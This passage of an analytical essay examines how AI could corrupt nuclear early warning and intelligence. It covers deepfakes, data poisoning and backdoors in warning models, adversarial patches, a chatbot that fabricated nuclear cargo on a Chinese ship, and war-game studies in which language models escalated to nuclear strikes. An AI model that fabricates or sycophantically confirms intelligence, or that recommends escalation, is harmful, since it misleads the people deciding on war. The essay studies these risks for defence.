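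In the *Foreign Affairs* article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Erin Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers how deepfakes could affect early warning. Launch on warning leaves only a few minutes for a decision. Dumbacher expects officials who receive a warning to check it against classified sources and unclassified ones, including foreign news and social media. An American president also sees fakes directly on a phone, and can legally order a launch without consulting anyone. A fake video might lead a president to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

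Her timing is open to question. There is little time to search social media in those few minutes, and a video cannot put a missile track on a radar screen. A deepfake would probably do more harm in the days before an alarm, by changing what leaders expect.

A forger with no access to a warning system can still make leaders more likely to believe a later false alarm. In the earlier example of a system with one false alarm a year, an alarm was about 5% likely to be true in a week with a 0.1% chance of attack. If fake videos of mobilising troops wrongly persuade leaders that the chance of attack is 1%, they will think the same alarm is 34% likely to be true. If the videos persuade them that the chance is 10%, they will think the alarm is 84% likely to be true.

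Some evidence suggests that experienced officers can fall for such material. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* describes an exercise in late 2025 in which military planners received accurate reports along with one fabricated news video. They repeatedly ignored the reports and ordered military action in a fictional region. But the account comes from Reality Defender, which made the video and sells deepfake detection. The account does not give the number of participants or describe a comparison group.

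Dumbacher recommends keeping AI out of early warning and nuclear command, apart from limited uses such as cybersecurity and switching on backup power. She wants intelligence agencies to track where AI-derived information came from and tell policymakers when material is synthetic. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, already labels machine-generated content in its reports. She would also require time for intelligence staff to validate the information behind a launch decision.

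Banning machine-learning models from missile warning would prevent attacks on those models, but a president could still watch a fake video on a phone. Labelling and validation would help with the video whether or not the warning system used AI. Dumbacher also groups spoofing with the errors that language models make on their own, but better training might reduce those errors without stopping a determined forger.

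### Who would want a false alarm?

A state that tricked a nuclear-armed rival into seeing an attack that wasn't happening would risk being destroyed in response. Hiding a real attack makes much more sense for a state planning a first strike, since it might destroy the rival's silos before their missiles could launch. Even this would be very risky, because the attacker could not rehearse the deception against the real system, and the rival's submarines would survive to retaliate even if the deception worked.

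A third party that wanted two other countries to fight might gain from a false alarm. An article from the Modern War Institute argues that such an actor could, in theory, use AI-assisted cyberattacks against early-warning satellites and radars, though few groups are likely to have the skill. Public alert systems are easier targets. In November 2026, *Residents Horrified as Hackers Seize Control of Emergency Alert System* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that unknown hackers had broadcast false warnings of nuclear attack to Russians and Ukrainians. The broadcasts show that someone is willing to fake a nuclear attack during a war that involves a nuclear power, but they are not evidence that anyone can enter a military warning network.

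A state might also cause false alarms to make a rival stop trusting its warning system. In a week with a 1% chance of attack, raising the rate from one false alarm a year to one a month would cut the chance that an alarm is true from 34% to about 4%. Leaders who had learned to ignore alarms might then ignore a real one, which would help the state if it later attacked. The safest time to cause false alarms would be a calm period, when hardly anyone would believe them. The state could also observe how the rival's forces responded, as an observer in June 1980 might have noticed American bomber crews starting their engines. But a crisis could begin before the false alarms stopped, and leaders might then believe one.

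Sometimes a government wants to cause fear without provoking a launch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) summarises an article by Polina Sinovets on Russia's October 2022 disinformation campaign about a supposed "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Sinovets argues that the campaign risked a war between Russia and NATO. It could have made that war more likely even if Russia did not want one.

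The most plausible cause of a false alarm may be an accident during an ordinary cyber operation. Spies who enter a network to copy data can damage it, and some faults can look like an attack, as the faulty chip did in 1980. Forces fighting a conventional war might also jam or hack the American satellites that warn of short-range missiles. Those satellites also warn of nuclear attack, so American officials could interpret the interference as preparation for a nuclear strike. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the danger to space systems is greater when countries combine nuclear and conventional warning.

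### Defences

*Robust training* means training a model on correctly labelled altered inputs so that similar alterations no longer fool it. It works best against manipulations that developers have thought of, and it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. In a warning system, that would mean more false alarms or more missed missiles. Results varied widely across Chen's seven detectors, which suggests that the choice of model also matters, but a detector that resists one patch may be vulnerable to another.

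*Control of data sources* is more promising for missile tracks than for web text. A military can record which sensor produced each example and who labelled it, and it can keep a trusted test set that no contractor handles. Finding 250 poisoned documents in the training text of a commercial language model is far harder. Souly and colleagues still see an advantage for the defender, because the attacker must plant the poisoned data before the defender inspects the data and the finished model.

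*Isolated networks* make it harder to steal a model, alter its data or trigger an accident from outside. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, recommends air gaps, meaning no direct connection, between early warning and launch commands. Such a gap would stop a deceived warning model from sending an order directly to the weapons, but the model's output could still mislead the officers who read it. Isolation also cannot block a misleading signal that arrives through the sensor, or a backdoor that was in the software when it was installed.

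Sensors that are hard to fool at the same time offer the best protection against a forged attack. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that the printed textures used to fool ordinary cameras do not work directly on thermal ones, because the two record different kinds of radiation. Some researchers have designed patches to fool both at once, but in Chen's comparison, one such patch hid people from a thermal detector only 21% of the time. Producing a false rocket plume and a matching false radar track would be even harder.

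Requiring two sensors to agree makes a real attack easier to hide, because the opponent needs to fool only one of them. If the opponent has an independent 10% chance of fooling each sensor, it has a 1% chance of forging an attack that both confirm, but a 19% chance of keeping at least one from detecting a real attack. Officers can reduce this risk by investigating a strong signal from one sensor even if the other detects nothing.

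Deepfakes need other safeguards because they bypass the sensors, and detection software is a weak one. According to anlen and Wojciak (2026), in *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments*, many detectors look mainly for signs of altered faces and become unreliable on fake explosions or landscapes. Investigators had this problem with a video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025. Fake footage of a nuclear crisis might well show launches and explosions but no faces. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, favours institutional safeguards over digital ones. For nuclear warning, that could mean a rule against showing any video in a conference with the president until an intelligence agency has traced its source.

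Sethi also proposes a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems and crisis communication channels. Governments would struggle to verify it, since espionage and preparation for sabotage can look alike inside a network. A ban could give commanders a reason to keep routine cyber operations away from those systems, but it would not restrain hackers outside government control.

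## Language models in intelligence analysis and decision support

Analysts now use language models to search, translate and summarise intelligence. A model can add a false claim at any of those steps, which can mislead leaders even when nobody has forged anything. This mostly threatens strategic warning, which depends on reports of a rival's actions rather than on sensors that detect a launch.

American forces already use language models in intelligence work. During a Pacific deployment in 2024, one Marine intelligence officer used them to translate and summarise foreign news, and another used AI to draft daily and weekly intelligence reports for his commanders. The second officer said staff still had to validate the sources, according to TechRider.ro's *Inteligența artificială învață să spioneze pentru armata SUA*, a Romanian summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

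Fortune (2024) reports that a contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence that the 80% was well calibrated. Testing the calibration would require a record of all the company's forecasts, including any of wars that didn't happen.

### How three documents become one sentence

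A language model writes text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, selects one of the likelier pieces, and repeats. When an analyst asks about a collection of reports, other software usually searches the collection first and adds the most relevant passages to the question. The model then answers with a plausible continuation of that combined text, but the basic procedure does not check whether the passages support the answer.

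Suppose an analyst asks a language model whether a rival is about to disperse its mobile missiles. The model's search finds a transcript of an intercepted phone call in which a driver says his unit might leave its base on Friday. It also finds an allied intelligence service's report on that call, and a newspaper article based on a leak of that report. The model answers, "Multiple sources confirm that missile units will leave their bases on Friday."

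The driver never mentioned missiles, so the model invented that detail. Such inventions are hard to notice because they fit the rest of the answer. This one also fits the analyst's suspicion, since the word "missile" came from the question. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. A chatbot may therefore tend to give the answer the user seems to expect. The analyst might have received a more accurate answer by asking what the unit was doing, without mentioning missiles.

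The model has also changed "might" to "will". Small changes like this add up when a conclusion depends on several claims. If three independent claims each have a 70% chance of being true, there is a 34% chance that all three are. A summary that drops "probably" from each claim makes the conclusion look certain.

"Multiple sources" is also wrong, because all three documents go back to one phone call. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. Suppose the analyst initially puts the chance of a dispersal at 10%, and such a call is three times as likely if a dispersal is planned as if it isn't. The call should raise the estimate to 25%. Treating the three documents as independent evidence, each as strong as the call, would raise it to 75%.

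A reader can't find the mistake from the sentence alone, because it no longer shows which document each part came from. If the analyst files the answer as a report, the next analyst's search may retrieve it as a fourth document that appears to confirm the other three.

People made all these errors long before language models existed. A tired analyst can overlook a "might", and agencies have often mistaken many reports from one source for reports from several. A language model makes the errors faster, and its polished writing lacks the hesitancy that might have alerted readers to them in a human draft.

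### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported the best-known case of such an error reaching a military operation. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes it in detail. In the spring, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's answer combined public information with classified intelligence from intercepted communications and other signals. It falsely described the ship as carrying parts for building nuclear weapons.

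The analyst used AI again to put the claim into the usual format of an intelligence report, then sent it to the military. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error, and stopped the operation.

The chatbot's answer introduced a false claim, and the AI formatting made the claim look as if it had passed the usual checks. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in this format. An officer who had seen the original chat might have asked for the manifest sooner.

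CNN based the account on four people it did not name. According to Schuler, only two of them described the boarding party. The statement that the episode "almost started a war" also comes from an unnamed source. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command for the Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, responded to CNN's questions. Many outlets repeated the story within days, but they relied on CNN, so counting their articles as confirmation would repeat the mistake in the example of the intercepted call.

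The retellings also changed details. Another headline in TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says the false report put "nuclear arms on board", although CNN described components of a weapons programme. In most accounts, the chatbot combined the public and secret information, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied the mixture. This difference matters for prevention because a chatbot that can search classified databases needs controls on what it retrieves and how it labels the results. If the analyst chose the material, the controls have to apply to what people enter.

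CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that the analyst used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, but offers no evidence for it. TechRadar adds that nobody has said which checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew of the error. The wording of the analyst's question is also unknown, so we can't tell whether the chatbot invented the cargo, misread an ambiguous entry or followed the analyst's own suspicion.

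No one can calculate how often such errors happen, because there is no public count of them or of the reports that AI helped to write correctly. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, one source told CNN that AI tools had produced other false information elsewhere in the intelligence community, which suggests a wider problem. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months, with tens of millions of prompts. Even a very low rate of serious errors would produce some at that scale, though most of those prompts probably had nothing to do with intelligence.

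Nuclear cargo is so rare that this kind of search is especially prone to false alarms. Suppose one ship in 100,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapon, and a chatbot wrongly reports such parts on one harmless ship in 1,000. If analysts checked every ship this way, they would receive about 100 false reports for each true one. The odds that the report was true may have been better in this case if analysts already had reasons to examine the ship. But the claim was unlikely enough that the original evidence should have been checked before anyone sent aircraft.

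The evidence supports the conclusion that a chatbot's error came close to causing a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and argues that the episode could have led to human extinction. That is conceivable, but American troops would first have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and the two governments would have had to keep escalating until one used nuclear weapons.

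The ship report resembles strategic warning, although it did not warn of an attack. As in strategic warning, an analyst inferred hidden activity from intelligence, no sensor had detected a launch, and officials had time to recheck the evidence. Officers who receive a satellite warning of a missile have no time to trace a claim back to its source.

That extra time is the main protection in strategic warning, because analysts often have no independent check like the radar that can confirm or contradict a satellite warning. Several intelligence reports may come from the same source, and a lack of further evidence may only mean that the rival is hiding its preparations. An undetected error, like a deepfake, can also make leaders more likely to believe a later false alarm.

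### Language models in simulated crises

A language model can give bad advice even when its facts are right. Researchers have studied this by having models play national leaders in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, one at a time, by having each control eight fictional nations. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

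Each simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. On every turn, the model chose actions for each nation from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model summarised the consequences. Rivera and colleagues then sorted the actions by severity and calculated an escalation score.

All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even from the neutral start. Escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. The nations tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. The models' explanations for violent actions sometimes included deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

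*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more detailed experiment at King's College London with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led rival nuclear-armed superpowers. On each turn, both assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

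The models chose from thirty options described in words. To measure escalation, Payne also gave each option a number, which the models did not see. The numbers ran from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting position, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

Each model took part fourteen times, counting both sides of the game against its own copy. The table converts Payne's percentages into counts.

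| Model | Reached "tactical use" (450 or more) | Reached "strategic threat" (850 or more) | Reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately. The game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent technical failures and unauthorised acts. Payne attributes both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war to this rule, although some of his footnotes describe them as the model's own choices. GPT-5.2 had chosen a nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other, both of which were already close to the top of the scale.

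None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The models could reduce the violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, its median peak level was 175 (nuclear posturing), and it reached 450 in only 17% of them. In games that ended on a fixed turn, the median peak was 900, and the model reached 450 every time. Payne cautions that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

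The models' forecasts resemble intelligence work more than their decisions to attack do. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be.

Some of the worst forecasts came just before a deadline. In one game, Claude was winning with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, which Claude interpreted as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini's assessment included the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs concealed a real strike, but Gemini still forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack that ended the game. An analyst who relied on similar forecasts could miss preparations for a surprise attack because the rival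 had shown restraint before.

### From a game to real advice

These experiments show that language models sometimes recommend nuclear escalation, but are much weaker evidence of how often a model would do so when advising a real government.

The prompts differ importantly from real use. Rivera and colleagues told each model that it was making decisions for a nation, and they gave some nations the goal of changing the world order. Payne described one of his superpowers as having a risk-tolerant leader. In both studies, the models had to choose actions, while an intelligence officer usually asks what the evidence shows. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their wording probably affected the results, but they found no significant change in escalation when they tried several variations of the basic instructions.

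Payne's scale can make the results look more precise than they are. A rise from 175 to 900 does not mean that GPT-5.2 became about five times as dangerous, because the distances between scores have no natural meaning. The order of the scale is also debatable, since a "final nuclear warning" scores 950 and an actual nuclear campaign scores 725. Payne counts every score of 450 or more as tactical nuclear use, so a model that jumped straight to a threat at 850 would apparently count as having used nuclear weapons. The first column of the table may therefore overstate how often the models used them.

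The models also had nothing to lose outside the game. In a game with a deadline, defeat on the last turn was final and nobody had to live in the country afterwards, which made a last-minute nuclear gamble more attractive. Two of Payne's games ended with a nuclear strike on that turn. Real leaders who survived would still have to govern after the deadline. Unlike a missile warning, which limits how long people can think, Payne's deadlines limited only the number of turns, and the models could write as much on the last turn as on any other.

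Twenty-one games are also too few to measure rare events. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in fourteen appearances. If those appearances were independent, the result would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

The biggest gap in Payne's study is that it had no human players, so it can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the game. Payne calls the models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards, but leaders in real crises faced real consequences. People playing the same game might also have used nuclear weapons freely.

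An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare language models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The result supports the concern about escalation, although the study used older models and shorter games than Payne's.

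For intelligence work, a model's sensitivity to framing may be more dangerous than a general tendency to escalate. Users could learn to discount advice that was always too aggressive, but they would find it much harder to correct for advice that changed with the wording of the question, especially if the wording reflected a fear they already had. For example, GPT-5.2's behavior changed sharply under deadlines, so someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have judged it the most cautious of the three models.

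### Keeping errors out of a warning

One safeguard is to attach a source to every claim, as the Pentagon's 2026 call for fusion software requires. The source should be a link to the exact passage in the original report, with a record of where that report got its information. Software could then show that the transcript, the allied report and the newspaper article all describe one phone call. For the Chinese ship, a link to the manifest entry would have let every reader quickly check the cargo. Readers still need to open the links, because a model can cite a genuine document that does not support its claim.

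Separate verification deals with that problem if the checker reads the original documents before seeing the model's conclusion. Someone who sees "nuclear components" first is likely to look for them in the manifest. Asking another chatbot is a poor substitute. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff". If that is right, a government chatbot and a commercial one could easily make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the conclusion is correct.

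The military had no common rule of this kind when CNN reported the incident. Schuler writes that different organisations used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

A third reply is to make the uncertainty explicit. The safest way is to keep the original wording, so that "might leave" stays "might leave" in every later summary. Asking the model for a percentage is less reliable, because it can produce "80%" as easily as any other text. Agencies could test those percentages by recording the model's forecasts of fairly common events, such as missile tests and military exercises, and counting how many came true. Good results would be encouraging but would not show that the model could forecast a nuclear attack, for which there are no past cases.

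The strictest safeguard is to keep text generated by language models out of the warning channel. Officers and leaders judging a possible attack would receive only sensor data and reports written by people. The case for this is strong in tactical warning, because a language model has little to add to a satellite detection and a radar track, and nobody would have time to check its summary.

A ban is harder to apply to strategic warning, because generated text may already be in the reports people use. The report on the Chinese ship looked like any other. A ban would work only if generated text kept its label through every copy and change of format. And as AI spread, readers would probably stop noticing a label that appeared on almost every page.

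Banning the tools entirely would also be risky. Intelligence agencies fear that the growth of surveillance data will overwhelm them without AI, according to Fortune, and a sign of a real attack could go unread. A reasonable compromise is to let a model search for relevant documents and translate them roughly, while a person reads the important ones and writes the assessment. The search could still miss something, but it would not add a false statement to the report.

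The timing of the check matters as much as the method. Officials found the error about the Chinese ship after aircraft had taken off. If they had found it a few minutes later, troops might already have been on the ship's deck. Checking before the analyst's report went out would have been safer and would have caused only a few hours' delay.

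## Why human operators may not catch the machine's errors

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship because someone looked at the original intelligence while there was still time. Most proposals for AI in early warning assume that a person will do the same whenever the software is wrong. That assumption is safe only if the person has enough time to check the software and something to check it against.

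### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. A missile-warning officer would make an error of commission by passing on the software's false alarm, and an error of omission by overlooking a real missile because the software had marked it as harmless.

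A complacent operator stops looking at the other evidence. People have little reason to keep checking a machine that has been right for months, so better software can weaken the human check on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Loss of skill is harder to fix than complacency, which an instruction to pay attention might correct. An officer who for years has seen only the tracks that passed a filter gets little practice with raw infrared data, and may be unable to identify a false plume even when looking carefully.

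People can also trust a machine too little. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. Distrust often comes from experience with a system's false alarms. The Space Force's experimental filter might still leave 240 false alarms per real event, in which case someone who dismissed every alert would be right 99.6% of the time. The same officer could easily make both mistakes, by ignoring routine alerts and then deferring to the rare one with a high score.

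### Approving is different from checking

Separate sensor data exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. An officer who sees only a label and a score, without such data, can do little more than approve the result. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* that as machines do more of the work in automated targeting, the human's role shrinks to approving what the machine has already identified.

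To check a warning, an officer needs information that did not pass through the same software, enough time and practice to interpret it, and the authority to disagree. The American timetable limits the first two. By Blair's timings, officers must report their confidence at least six minutes before any radar could detect the missile, so they have no second sensor to check the warning against. They can still examine the raw infrared data and ask whether the attack makes sense, as Petrov did.

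Operators who defer to the machine can miss many more false alarms. Suppose an operator who works independently catches 90% of false alarms. If the operator instead defers to the machine in 60% of cases and catches nothing in those, they catch 90% of the remaining 40%, which is 36% of the total. The share of false alarms that pass rises from 10% to 64%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, and its last column gives the improvement in the software needed to cancel the effect of deference.

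| Cases in which the operator defers | False alarms caught | False alarms passed | Cut in false alarms needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | none |
| 20% | 72% | 28% | 2.8-fold |
| 40% | 54% | 46% | 4.6-fold |
| 60% | 36% | 64% | 6.4-fold |
| 80% | 18% | 82% | 8.2-fold |

For example, suppose an old system produced 100 false alarms and its operators, who never deferred to it, let ten pass. If new software produced only ten false alarms but operators deferred to it 60% of the time, about six would pass. The number of false alarms would fall by 90%, but the number that got past the operators would fall by only about a third.

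A second operator helps less when both operators trust the same display, because their shared trust is a common cause of failure. Two operators whose errors were independent would let through only 1% of false alarms, but if both deferred to the display in the same 60% of cases, just over 60% would still pass.

Deference also has a benefit, but only when the machine raises the alarm. If an operator working independently would wrongly dismiss 10% of true alarms, deferring to the machine in 60% of cases would cut that to 4%. Like a lower reporting threshold, this means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. When the machine labels a real missile as harmless, deference makes a missed attack more likely.

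### The Patriot shootdowns

The 60% in the example is invented, since no public source gives a figure for missile-warning crews. In the closest documented military case, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot's computers classified tracks by programmed criteria rather than machine learning, so the case concerns trust in automation generally.

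On 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado descending towards its base. The radar screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The crew had about a minute to decide. The system sent the aircraft a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The crew fired and shot down the Tornado, killing both airmen.

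The British board of inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms. The system's classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

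The battery's crew also had little independent information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace picture. The battery had not loaded one set of IFF codes, and the Tornado's own IFF had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The missing reply looked like evidence of an enemy, but it did not show whether the aircraft was hostile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

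Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a Navy F/A-18. A military investigation attributed the pilot's death at least partly to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a December 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's overall performance and counted about 41,000 friendly sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in thirty days, SpaceNews reports. With some 4,600 friendly flights for each missile, even a low rate of misidentification was dangerous. According to MIT Technology Review, the board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. It also found that batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft.

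The board recommended more operator involvement and control. That alone would not have saved the Tornado, because a more involved Patriot crew would still have had only a minute to decide and the same information on its screen. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who later led the effort to improve Patriot operators' vigilance, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. They show that a human decision can add very little protection, but two losses are too few to estimate how often this happens.

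### Experiments on aircraft identification

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured deference directly with a simpler task. They tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

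In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the middle group knows enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

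Switching was not always a mistake, because about half the advice was correct. The top of the curve is also based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In the easier rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

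The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the young members of the public. West Point's training may explain the difference, but the cadets also already knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. They were better at identifying aircraft too, getting 77% right during practice against the public's 52%, although the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this skill.

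The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and concludes that under-trust was far more common than automation bias. This result is weaker than it looks, because the cadets' figure seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The figure comes from 516 rounds, about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice.

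These rates are far below the 64% in the deference example, but that may not mean the example is too pessimistic, because the experiments made deference less likely. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, could check the advice against the picture in the easier rounds, and had not seen the AI be right hundreds of times in a row. A warning officer might have none of these protections. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, which matter most for a filter that hides tracks.

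### Cognitive limits and too much information

Today's AI could also cause problems for leaders even when nobody has passed on a false report. Besides flooding them with information, it could amplify blind spots in human thinking, as Slovic and Lin argue in their October 2026 article.

Slovic and Lin (2020) described some of these blind spots. One is psychic numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. Another is the prominence effect, in which the consideration that is easiest to defend, such as national security, leads people to neglect the others. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) adds that people appalled by a nuclear strike that would kill thousands may support it as a lesser evil when the alternative is an attack that would kill millions.

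A decision-support system could trigger this last effect just by listing options side by side. Even if every number were correct and an officer looking for errors found none, the comparison could still make a nuclear strike seem moderate.

Extra information is of little use to a president who has no time to absorb it. Blair allows about one minute for the briefing on the threat and the responses, which is roughly 150 words at an ordinary speaking pace. A person or a machine has to choose those words from everything a fusion system produces, and the president cannot check what was left out.

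The evidence comes mostly from general psychology, not from studies of leaders using AI in a nuclear crisis. The European Leadership Network, a London research group, has begun to study this setting with a prototype simulation that combined uncertain information with AI-assisted inputs. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Paul, 2026) reports on the workshop, whose participants included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. The participants' reflections can suggest what to test, but they do not measure how real leaders would behave.

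### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, which overstates the commitment. A president could read a machine's summary before deciding and still meet the requirement for human control.

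The table sets that statement beside other commitments, as they stood on the public record in late 2026.

| Commitment | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement with no verification; neither side is known to have withdrawn it |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Policy; the head of Strategic Command repeated it to Congress in 2025 |
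| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including human action in carrying out the president's decisions | A statement of policy in law, with no test that a system must pass |
| Britain and France, 2022 | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Political commitment, made jointly with the United States |
| Russia | No equivalent public pledge | Until January 2025 it refused to discuss nuclear risk reduction separately from Ukraine |
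| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Training to reduce automation bias, for military AI in general | Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024 |

The account of Russia's refusal comes from a 2025 Asia Research Institute opinion piece, *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't*. The piece proposed turning the US-China statement into a pact, but no such pact is publicly known. Chatham House suggests widening the agreement to all nuclear-armed states, or asking leaders to make separate statements if a joint one proves too difficult.

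Critics object that these pledges cover the decision to launch but not the steps before it. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses the Chinese ship report to show the limits of having a human in the loop. In nuclear warning, a classifier could mislabel a cloud, a fusion model could raise its score, and an officer could approve the result with high confidence. A president who then ordered a launch would still have kept the promise in the US-China statement.

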